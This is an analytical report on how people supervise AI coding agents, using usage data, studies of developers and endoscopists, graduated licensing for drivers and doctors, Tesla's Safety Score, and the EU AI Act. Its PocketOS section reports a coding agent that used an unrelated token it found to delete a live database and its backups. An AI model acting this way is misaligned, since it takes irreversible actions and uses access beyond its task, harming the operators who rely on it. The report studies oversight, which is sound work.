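Anthropic has published the largest set of data on how people's supervision changes as they gain experience with an agent. Its February 2026 analysis covered people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. If a turn is the agent's work from when it starts to when it stops, users with around ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

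Anthropic argues that new users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. It interprets the two trends together as a sign of active monitoring, and bases its advice against mandatory approvals on this interpretation. The figures are evidence against the simplest kind of complacency, because people who had stopped watching altogether would interrupt less.

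The shift to auto-approve probably doesn't explain the whole rise in interruptions. If auto-approve went from 20% to 40% of sessions and nothing else changed, the overall rate could rise from 5% to 9% of turns only if people interrupted about 1% of turns when approving manually and 21% when using auto-approve. This assumes that sessions in both modes have the same number of turns. A gap that large seems implausible, so something else has probably changed too.

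#### Harder tasks and longer turns

Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on more challenging work, which needs more human input. People interrupt more often on complex tasks, and the agent stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

Experienced users' turns may also be longer, which gives them more chances to interrupt. If their turns contained twice as many actions as new users' turns, their 9% interruption rate per turn would be slightly lower per action than new users' 5%. Anthropic did not publish a per-action rate. Its later study of expertise doesn't settle this, because it rated people's knowledge of the task rather than how long they had used the tool.

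#### The default setting

At the time, Claude Code asked for approval unless the user changed the setting, so everyone started with close oversight. Some of the rise in auto-approve must therefore come from people finding the option they would have preferred from the start, and they may not have learned anything about the agent's reliability in the meantime. Now that auto mode is the default, the same analysis would make a user who had never thought about permissions look like an experienced user from 2025 who had come to trust the agent.

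#### Who keeps using the tool

Selective retention could produce a similar curve even if no one's behavior changed. Users had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750 between mid-September and mid-February, so the veterans are heavy users. Many people who tried the tool and gave up are counted among the newcomers but not the veterans.

Suppose one new user in six is an enthusiast who auto-approves 45% of sessions, and the rest auto-approve 15%. The average for new users is then 20%. If nearly all the users who reach 750 sessions are enthusiasts, the average among them is over 40%, even though no one has changed their behavior. Anthropic could check this by looking at the first sessions of users who later reached 750. If those users already auto-approved 40% of the time, experience explains little of the increase.

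#### Why people interrupt

Neither measure shows whether anyone caught an error. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In the largest group, 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People also interrupted because they had enough help to continue alone (7%), wanted to do the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%). At most about a third of interruptions look like someone catching a mistake, and Anthropic did not report whether that share rises with experience.

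Fewer interventions can also be a good sign. Among Anthropic's own staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have intervened less because the agent had improved, yet an employer that measured vigilance by interventions would have rated them lower.

The most cautious conclusion is that experienced users supervise differently. To find out whether they supervise better, Anthropic would have to show the same planted errors to users with ten sessions of experience and users with 750, then compare how many errors each group stopped.

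### How professional developers keep control

*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) looked more closely at what experienced people do. The title refers to "vibe coding", which means accepting an agent's code without studying it. The researchers watched 13 developers use agents for 45 minutes each and surveyed 99 others, all with at least three years of professional experience.

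The developers they watched supervised closely, but how they did so depended on whether they knew the field:

- Nine were working within their own expertise, and all nine carefully reviewed every change the agent made.
- Three were working outside it. They let the agent lead the implementation and did not necessarily read its code. Instead they watched its decisions and tested the results, for example by refusing to let it install extra software or by running the program through a debugger.
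- One was reorganising an unfamiliar program and wrote the code himself, using the agent to explain how the program worked.

The three people working outside their field were still experienced programmers, one with nine years of professional practice. Their general experience helped them stay sceptical and run tests, but it did not lead them to review the code as the others did. This fits the earlier evidence that oversight skill is fairly specific to the work, and is a reason not to widen an agent's permissions for all tasks just because its user is senior.

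The developers also kept the agent's steps small. Two of them had plans of more than 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at once. In the survey, respondents said they modified the agent's code about half the time, and 65 of the 99 cited their own expertise as critical to using agents well. They judged agents suitable for simple tasks by 33 responses to one, and unsuitable for complex tasks by 16 to three.

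Huang and colleagues' participants seem to have supervised agents more closely than the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed, who rarely watched an agent work and often relied on its plan or on passing tests. One likely reason is that researchers were watching Huang and colleagues' participants and asking them questions, which would make most people more thorough. The survey also deliberately recruited people interested in AI tools, and all the fieldwork took place between August and October 2025, when agents were weaker than they are now.

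The findings are compatible with Anthropic's, since a developer can auto-approve an agent's actions and still read all the changes before accepting them. But Huang and colleagues did not count errors either. One developer used agents to move a program to a new framework in three days instead of about two weeks, and said, "I don't think we've caught a single bug." The work may well have had no bugs, but a team that was poor at finding them would have said the same.

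### Skills that fade or never form

Overseers can also lose the knowledge that supervision depends on. In Bainbridge's example from process control, experienced operators change a setting with few adjustments and the output moves smoothly to its new level, while inexperienced operators overshoot in both directions. Physical skills like this deteriorate when people don't use them, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may perform like an inexperienced one when the system fails. Bainbridge adds that early automated plants relied on operators who had learned by running them manually, and that later operators would not have that background. Most of today's senior developers are like those early operators, because they learned to program before agents existed.

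Anthropic found that in a typical Claude Code session, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it, such as which files to change and what code to write. A developer who works this way for a year gets plenty of practice at planning but much less at the implementation details where silent defects occur.

#### Endoscopists after routine AI use

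The best-known recent evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible polyps during colonoscopies. The 19 endoscopists were all experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

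Before they began using the software, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This was an observational study, so something else could have changed at the same time. The centres were busier in the second period, with 1,382 examinations, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first, and hurried doctors may find less. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill practised thousands of times. The endoscopists may instead have got used to waiting for the software to point things out, a change in attention that might be easier to reverse. Either change would make an overseer less likely to catch what a system misses.

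#### Programmers learning with AI help

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers, mostly junior, to complete tasks with a Python library they didn't know. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant. All 52 then took a quiz without it.

Those who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and the others averaged 67%. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, which is probably the quiz topic closest to overseeing an agent. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

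Participants who asked the assistant to explain concepts did better on the quiz than those who had it write the code for them. But participants chose their own approach, so the more curious ones might have learned more anyway.

Because the experiment assigned people to AI at random, it is stronger evidence of cause than the colonoscopy study. But its participants failed to gain a skill, whereas the endoscopists may have lost one they had. It also measured learning over about an hour with a chat assistant, so it can't show whether people would catch up after months of work. Neither study followed people overseeing agents, so the claim by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi that overseeing itself weakens the overseer is plausible but unproven.

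For an employer, the coding experiment is the more worrying of the two. An expert whose skills have faded once knew what to look for and may recover with practice. A junior developer who has always had an agent may never have learned what to look for, and their employer could easily make the mistake of assuming that two years of smooth delegation had taught them.

#### Practice without the system

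Briefly doing a task by hand may make people better at supervising its automation. Lee and See describe a flight simulation in which participants monitored an automated engine display while they also steered and managed fuel. After the researchers had them do the engine task themselves for ten minutes, they were substantially better at detecting later failures of the automation. Ten minutes is too short to rebuild a lost skill, so the gain probably came from renewed attention.

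A software team could try the same thing by having each reviewer write one small change by hand every week in the part of the program they oversee. If a review takes ten minutes and costs $10, the figure used earlier, an hour of this would cost about $60. The team could then use seeded errors to see whether detection rates improve, and drop the exercise if they don't.

### The PocketOS deletion

Experience with an agent also doesn't guarantee that its operator knows what the agent can access. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was supposed to be working in staging, a separate copy for testing.

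Crane, the company's founder, gave his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He wrote that the agent ran into a problem with its login details and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway. It found a token, a string of characters that gives software access to an account, in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed the holder to delete live data. The deletion took nine seconds and required no confirmation. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so they were deleted too, and the most recent other backup Crane could find was three months old.

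Railway agrees on the main facts. Abdelwahab writes on the company's blog that the request carried a valid token and that Railway's system treated it like any other command. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, put more of the blame on the customer's side. In a statement reported by 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026), Cooper described a "rogue customer AI" with a token that had full permissions. He also said the AI had used an old route into the system that lacked Railway's usual delay on deletions.

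Tom's Hardware reports that anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their mind, but a deletion sent by software took effect immediately. A user with years of experience on the website could therefore wrongly assume that an agent's deletions could also be undone. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both.

The damage was smaller than it first appeared, because Railway also kept disaster backups. Crane and Cooper both say it restored the data within 30 minutes of Cooper getting involved.

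One incident can't show how often agents do this, or whether it happens less to experienced operators. It became news because it was dramatic, and nobody counts the times an agent finds a powerful token and doesn't use it. Most of the details about the agent come from Crane, who had reason to be angry with both suppliers. The "confession" in his title is also weak evidence, because a model's explanation of its action can be convincing but have little to do with the actual cause.

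The case also doesn't show that a more skilled overseer would have prevented the loss. Without an approval prompt, nobody could have read and stopped the command in nine seconds. With a prompt, the operator would have needed to know that the volume held live data, that the token could delete it and that the backups would be deleted too. A specialist could have checked all three beforehand and replaced the token with one that could only manage web addresses. The restricted token would have protected PocketOS regardless of the operator's experience.

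## Do graduated licences work where they have been tried?

A restricted token limits the damage an agent can do under any overseer, but an employer may want to give more freedom to overseers who show they can handle it. A graduated licence grants that freedom in stages. Young drivers and trainee doctors are already subject to such systems, so there is some evidence on whether the stages improve safety and which parts matter.

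### The parts of a graduated licence

*Meta-Analysis of Graduated Driver Licensing Laws* (Masten, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) describes the three stages that American states put new teenage drivers through. Learners drive only with a licensed adult. They can then drive alone, but typically not late at night or with several young passengers. Finally, they get a full licence. The states set different ages, waiting periods and practice requirements, and some let only teenagers with no crashes or convictions move to the next stage.

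The table sets the parts of a driver's licence beside a hypothetical licence to oversee the agent that maintains the refund script.

| Part | Young driver | Overseer of the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Entry test | Road rules and eyesight | Finding errors in sample changes |
| Supervised practice | Driving beside a licensed adult | Reviewing changes that a specialist also reviews |
| Restricted stage | Driving alone, but not late at night | Approving changes alone if they affect only refunds under $50 |
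| Promotion | A minimum period, and in some states a clean record | Catching enough seeded errors |
| Expiry | Renewal after several years | A new test after a model update |
| Withdrawal | Suspension for serious offences | A second approver for anyone who misses too many seeded errors |

The entry test and the promotion rule are meant to select capable people, and supervised practice is meant to make them more capable. The restricted stage instead keeps people out of dangerous situations, so it can prevent accidents even if nobody's ability changes.

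### Licensing the person or the machine

A licence can also apply to the machine. Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems* that familiar routines such as driving exams may build trust in autonomous systems better than technical checklists do. An opinion article in The Hill describes an exam of this kind from Mcity, a vehicle-testing centre at the University of Michigan. The first part puts a self-driving vehicle through roughly 50 road tests, and the second tests the software on especially dangerous situations. Mcity reports that the road tests revealed faults in several commercial systems.

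Finding such faults is useful whether or not the exam builds trust. Trust could do harm if people hear that an agent has "passed its driving test" and stop checking work the test never covered.

One proposal for an "AI driver's licence" would test the user instead. Anyone wanting to use an advanced AI system would first complete an online course on safety and ethics, lasting perhaps five to twelve hours, and pass an exam. A single licence would cover every advanced system and normally wouldn't expire. The main aim is to prevent misuse, and a registry of users might help with that. The scheme would do much less for oversight. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had taken a 20-hour course that covered evaluating AI output, and faulty advice still lowered their scores. A general licence also couldn't show whether its holder can read a refund script.

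The two kinds of licence address different parts of the same risk. In the earlier worked example, replacing the beginner with the advanced overseer halves the share of tasks that end with an uncaught error, from about 4.2% to 2.1%. Keeping the beginner and switching to an agent that errs half as often has the same effect, provided its errors are no harder to spot. An employer can compare the cost of a better agent with the cost of a better reviewer, but it needs to test the two separately to know how much each reduces the risk.

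### What happened to young drivers

Three reviews find that graduated licences reduce crashes among the youngest drivers. *Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers* (Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling, 2022) covers 34 studies found in searches up to 2009. *Graduated driver licensing and motor vehicle crashes involving teenage drivers* (Zhu, Cummings and colleagues) combines results from 11 American states and one Canadian province. Masten and colleagues combine 14 studies, mostly of individual states.

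| Review | Crashes counted | Age 16 | Age 17 | Age 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues | All, in the first year | 15.5% fewer (median) | Not given | Not given |
| Zhu and colleagues | Those causing injury or death | 22% fewer | 6% fewer | No change |
| Masten and colleagues | All types combined | 16% fewer | 11% fewer | No reliable change |

The three reviews cover many of the same laws, so their findings are not independent. Most of the studies compare crash rates before and after a law, or between places with and without one, and use other age groups or states to account for general trends in road safety. Nobody randomly assigned teenagers to a licensing system. The result for 16-year-olds is consistent across study designs, but the result for 17-year-olds is less so. Masten and colleagues found an 18% reduction for 17-year-olds in simple before-and-after studies, but only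 4% in stronger studies that followed crash rates over time, and the 4% was not statistically significant.

#### Less driving or better driving

A law can reduce crashes among 16-year-olds by keeping some of them from driving. If a law only delayed licences, crashes per teenager would fall but crashes per licensed teenager would not. Masten and colleagues found that total crashes among 16-year-olds fell by 17% per teenager but only 7% per licensed driver, and the 7% could have been chance. For 17-year-olds, the reductions were 17% and 5%. Even the smaller reductions can't be credited to skill alone, because a licensed teenager who obeys a curfew also drives less.

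Karaca-Mandic and Ridgeway (2010), in *Behavioral impact of graduated driver licensing on teenage driving risk and exposure*, separated the two effects more directly. They used police reports from 12 states from 1990 to 2005 to compare crashes between two teenagers, between two adults, and between a teenager and an adult.

A simplified example shows how these proportions help distinguish less driving from safer driving. Suppose teenagers drive half as much as before and encounter other drivers at random. Crashes between two teenagers then fall by about three-quarters, because such encounters are a quarter as common, while crashes between a teenager and an adult fall by half. If teenagers instead drive as much as before but each is half as likely to cause a crash, crashes between two teenagers fall by only half. Crashes between a teenager and an adult fall by less than half, because the adults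 cause as many as before.

Karaca-Mandic and Ridgeway concluded that graduated licences prevented accidents among 15- to 17-year-olds by limiting how much they drove, mainly at night, rather than by improving their driving. Teenagers who had completed the system did not drive better afterwards either.

The results for 18-year-olds suggest the same thing. If the restricted years produced better drivers, some benefit should remain after the restrictions end, but the reviews found none. HealthDay reported that a 2011 study led by Masten found 12% more fatal crashes among 18-year-olds in states with the strongest laws, and 26% fewer among 16-year-olds. The later meta-analysis did not confirm an increase, and Masten and colleagues consider the question unsettled. The question is hard to settle because the 18-year-olds in these studies include people who never held a graduated licence. According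 to *Driver licensing and reasons for delaying licensure among young adults ages 18-20*, some experts suspect that teenagers wait until 18 to avoid the restrictions, and so start driving without the restrictions or the practice.

Another encouraging result comes from *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2022), a study of 136,643 people. It found that applicants aged 16 and 17, who had to follow graduated licensing rules and take driver training, did better on the licence exam than exempt applicants aged 18 to 24. The training may have helped, but people who apply at 16 could differ from those who apply at 22 in many other ways, such as how much help their parents give them.

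#### Which parts seem to matter

Masten and colleagues found no evidence that requiring a clean record for promotion or a minimum number of practice hours had any benefit, though these are two of the parts of graduated licensing most relevant to overseers. Crashes among 16-year-olds were 20% lower under programmes that promoted drivers regardless of their record, and 21% lower under those that required a clean one. Among 17-year-olds, the programmes that required a clean record looked better, but the difference could easily have been chance. Crashes among 16-year-olds were 29% lower where the law set no minimum practice hours, 21% lower where it required 40 and 15% lower where it required 50. Practice is unlikely to have made anyone drive worse, because the programmes also differed in other ways and a legal minimum doesn't show how much teenagers practised.

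Longer learner periods looked more effective. Crashes among 16-year-olds were 12% lower under programmes with a six-month learner period and 40% lower under programmes with a 12-month one. But a longer learner period leaves less of the year for driving alone, and that could again explain the drop. Studies that tried to isolate the effect of the learner period generally found no benefit.

It makes sense that requiring a clean record would do little to screen out riskier learners. Suppose half of learners have a 5% chance of crashing within six months and the other half have a 10% chance. After six months, 95% of the safer group and 90% of the riskier group have a clean record. Promoting only learners with a clean record therefore raises the safer group's share of those promoted from 50% to about 51%.

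### How hospitals widen a trainee's independence

Medical training comes closer to setting autonomy by person and task. Teaching hospitals increasingly divide a doctor's work into "entrustable professional activities", such as leading a ward round, and decide how much supervision a trainee needs for each. A trainee can therefore work independently on one activity and under close supervision on another. *Defining activities in neurovascular microsurgery training* gives the most common scale, which has five levels:

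1. The trainee watches but does not perform the activity.
2. The trainee performs it under direct, active supervision.
3. The trainee performs it with a supervisor who is quickly available on request.
4. The supervisor stays at a distance or checks the work afterwards.
5. The trainee supervises more junior colleagues.

Supervising other people comes last on this scale, after the trainee can do the work without close supervision. With coding agents, supervision often comes first. On their first day, a beginner who has never written a database query can be supervising an agent that writes them.

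Supervisors also make smaller decisions from case to case. *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees* gives the example of a senior medical student who takes a history from a 29-year-old woman with a cough. The supervising doctor might stay in the room or judge from the student's summary afterwards. If the patient is a 49-year-old man who also has chest pain, the doctor may want to be more closely involved, because missing something could do more harm even though the student's skill is the same.

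#### How reliable the decisions are

These decisions are less rigorous than the scale suggests. *Defining activities* explains what the levels mean, but the profession has no agreed way to tell which level a trainee has reached. *Ward rounds in internal medicine*, which tests a checklist for observing trainees, says there is no known gold standard for when to entrust a task, and its checklist gives no clear threshold between levels. *It does not have to be either or!* reports that in everyday practice supervisors usually decide without comprehensive structured observation or objective measurement. They also consider whether the trainee is conscientious and truthful. Considering character is reasonable, since a trainee who hides mistakes is dangerous at any level of skill, but it leaves room for favouritism. *Beyond the Numbers* lists the supervisor's readiness to trust people among the influences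 on the decision, so two equally able trainees could get different levels under different supervisors.

*Relationship of Preceptor Ad-hoc Entrustment Decisions to Students' Clinical Skills Performance* warns that workplace assessments can reflect a supervisor's bias, and that supervisors can give inconsistent ratings even when they broadly agree on a trainee's performance. These problems probably matter most for borderline trainees, for whom a formal licence would also be most useful.

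More observations should make decisions about a trainee's independence more dependable. *Dependability of Entrustable Professional Activity Portfolios in Otorhinolaryngology Residency* uses ratings of ear, nose and throat trainees across Taiwan, made between August 2022 and May 2026, to estimate how many observations and assessors are needed for a dependable decision. It separates differences between trainees from differences due to the assessor, the activity and the workplace. A company could analyse its overseers' scores in the same way. If a developer's score depends mainly on which specialist marked the test, the company should add specialists before it adds test items.

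Even a consistent rating may not predict good outcomes. In *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice*, doctors rated higher for professionalism and communication at the end of training got better reviews from patients in their first year of independent work. These were general ratings of ability, not entrustment decisions. The same article cites a study of general surgeons that found no association between overall ratings in training and later complications. Ratings may therefore predict patients' experience of a doctor better than they predict surgical outcomes. A licence for overseers would have the same problem if it were based on how thorough their comments looked rather than on the errors they caught.

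#### After the trainee qualifies

Supervision continues after formal entrustment. In *Residents' Experiences of Learning, Working, and Developing in Entrustable Professional Activity-Based Training*, trainee doctors say that once a committee has entrusted them with an activity, they are expected to decide for themselves when they need help. Some found the new freedom unsettling, and several felt they had to justify asking for help in fairly simple cases. One said they now tended to discuss things more often.

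An employer that licenses overseers could create the same pressure. A developer licensed to approve refund changes alone may hesitate to admit finding one confusing. The employer could reduce this risk by treating requests for a second opinion as normal and never counting them against the developer's licence.

### Tesla's Safety Score

Tesla tried a simpler kind of licence, in which software scored drivers and the score determined who got a more autonomous system. In September 2021, it let owners in the United States request the test version of Full Self-Driving, which could steer, brake and make turns on city streets while the driver stayed ready to take over. Applicants had to let Tesla monitor their driving.

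The original Safety Score used five measures. Tesla's published formula, with its numbers rounded, first predicted how often a driver would crash:

*P* = 0.683 × 1.014^*w* × 1.127^*b* × 1.020^*t* × 1.001^*f* × 1.317^*a*

Here *w* is the number of forward-collision warnings per 1,000 miles, *b* is the percentage of braking that was hard, *t* is the percentage of turning that was aggressive, and *f* is the percentage of time spent following too closely. The last measure, *a*, is 1 if the car had shut off Autopilot, Tesla's older assistance system, because the driver ignored repeated warnings, and 0 otherwise. The score was 115.4 − 22.5*P*, so a driver with no recorded faults scored 100. One forced shut-off reduced an otherwise perfect score to about 95.

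In October 2021, Tesla began by giving access to about 1,000 owners with perfect scores. It gradually accepted lower scores, and in November 2022 it opened the system to any North American buyer who requested it. The score therefore determined when people got access but did not permanently limit who could have it.

Only the forced shut-off directly measured how someone supervised an automated system. The other four measures mostly captured ordinary driving. A smooth driver might still daydream while the car steers itself, just as a good programmer might approve an agent's code without reading it. The score also gave drivers a reason to run a yellow light when stopping would have meant braking hard.

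There seems to be no public evidence on whether selecting drivers this way prevented crashes. A low crash rate among the first users would not show that it did, since careful drivers crash less anyway. Tesla could have compared drivers who just reached the cutoff with drivers who just missed it. The two groups would have been nearly alike except for their access to the system, so comparing them would at least have shown whether access made drivers near the cutoff more or less likely to crash. An employer that sets a pass mark for overseers could make a similar comparison between people just above and just below it.

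### Two accounts of a sign-off rule at Amazon

In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon had adopted a rule based on seniority. Amazon denies it.

The newspaper described a meeting on 10 March about a series of outages on Amazon's shopping site, one of which had left customers unable to check out or see prices for about six hours. Ars Technica carried the story as *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), which quotes a briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. According to The Decoder's summary, *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted code change. Amazon already reviewed code, but a separate approval for AI-assisted work would be new.

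Amazon denies reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It says the meeting was a routine weekly review, the outages were unrelated, and only one of them involved AI tools. In that one, according to Amazon, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also says that none of the outages involved AI-written code, and it blames its systems for letting one team's error spread too far.

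Other reporting doesn't settle the matter. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, says that the Financial Times saw two versions of the briefing document, and that somebody deleted a reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. CNBC obtained a note in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. Rogelberg (2026), in *'Proceed with caution'*, reports both the sign-off rule and Amazon's statement that no such rule exists. Treadwell may have proposed a rule that the company never introduced, but nobody has confirmed this.

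We therefore can't tell from this case whether sign-off by senior staff works. If the rule existed, it granted the licence by job title, without testing whether a senior engineer could catch an agent's mistakes. It could also have overloaded the senior engineers. If one of them covers ten juniors who each make five AI-assisted changes a day, and each review takes ten minutes, the reviews take more than eight hours a day.

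Such a check on AI-written code might never have applied to the incident that Amazon does acknowledge, because the AI tool gave advice and the engineer acted on it. A senior engineer could have helped only by knowing that the wiki was out of date. Limiting how far one engineer's mistake could spread would have helped regardless of who noticed it.

### What European law requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act regulates the overseer's competence for "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and education. Two of its articles divide responsibility for this between the company that supplies a system and the organisation that uses it.

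Article 14 requires the supplier to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watchlist, two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

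Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the support they need. A bank could not comply just by naming a junior employee who has no power to overrule a credit decision.

Neither article creates an individual licence. The law sets no exam, stages or expiry date for an overseer, and it doesn't define how much competence is necessary. The duty falls on the organisation, which fails to comply if an overseer is unqualified, whereas an unlicensed driver commits an offence personally. This avoids some of the unfair blame that Passi and Singh worry about. The duty also covers authority and support, which an exam can't provide. But because the standard is so general, an employer could claim that its staff are competent on the basis of attendance certificates from a short course, when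 their results on seeded errors would be much better evidence.

Under the original Act, these duties were to apply to most listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, so an employer needs to check which date applies to its system. A more general duty to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough took effect in February 2025, though the Commission proposed weakening that too.

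The high-risk rules would usually cover an agent that ranks job applicants but not one that edits a refund script, even if the same company used the same underlying model for both.

### What carries over to AI agents

Restrictions are the part of a driver's graduated licence that carries over best to AI agents, because they have the most evidence behind them and companies can enforce them more easily than states can. Masten and colleagues point out that a curfew does little unless teenagers know about it and obey it, and the police enforce it, whereas software can block an agent from touching the live database. Restrictions have a similar drawback in both settings, since they prevent teenagers from making some useful trips and overseers from doing some useful work.

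Promotion based on a clean record carries over badly from driving to overseeing AI agents, because an overseer can miss a silent defect and never find out, while drivers know when they have crashed. Deliberately planted errors are a better basis for promotion. Suppose an employer thinks someone is equally likely to oversee like the beginner or the advanced programmer in the earlier example. If that person catches a single planted error, the chance that they oversee like the advanced programmer rises from 50% to about 77%. Six months without a crash moved the corresponding figure for drivers by one percentage point. The detection rates are rough, but the gap is large enough that planted errors should still be far more informative than a clean record.

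A bigger problem is that agents change quickly. Someone who learned to drive in one car can usually drive another, because the controls and dangers are similar. A licence to oversee an agent may no longer be valid after the next model update. On the earlier figures, testing an advanced overseer pays for itself after 59 runs when the potential loss is $1,000. If monthly updates made the test result invalid, full testing would be worthwhile only for tasks that come up at least about twice a day. For rarer tasks, the employer would do better to restrict the agent or send the work to a specialist.

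The variety of tasks is easier to handle. Hospitals grant independence for one activity at a time and still let the supervisor step in when a case is unusual. A company could likewise license a developer for routine refund changes but require a second opinion whenever a change affects tax. It shouldn't rely on a supervisor's general impression, as hospitals often do, because it can measure how many planted errors the developer catches.

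A strict licence might also lead people to avoid it. Teenagers may wait until they turn 18 to get a driving licence, and employees who can't get permission might run an agent from a personal account that the company can't see. The point about employees is a guess, but a company can test it by asking them anonymously and by making the licensed route quick to use.

A company that tries a graduated licence should measure harm per task as well as total harm, or it will repeat the confusion over young drivers. Suppose its staff accept 1,000 agent changes a month, and 20 of them contain a harmful error. Under the licence, they accept 700 changes, and 14 contain such an error. The total has fallen by 30%, but the rate is still 2%. The licence has reduced how much staff use the agent without improving how well they supervise it.
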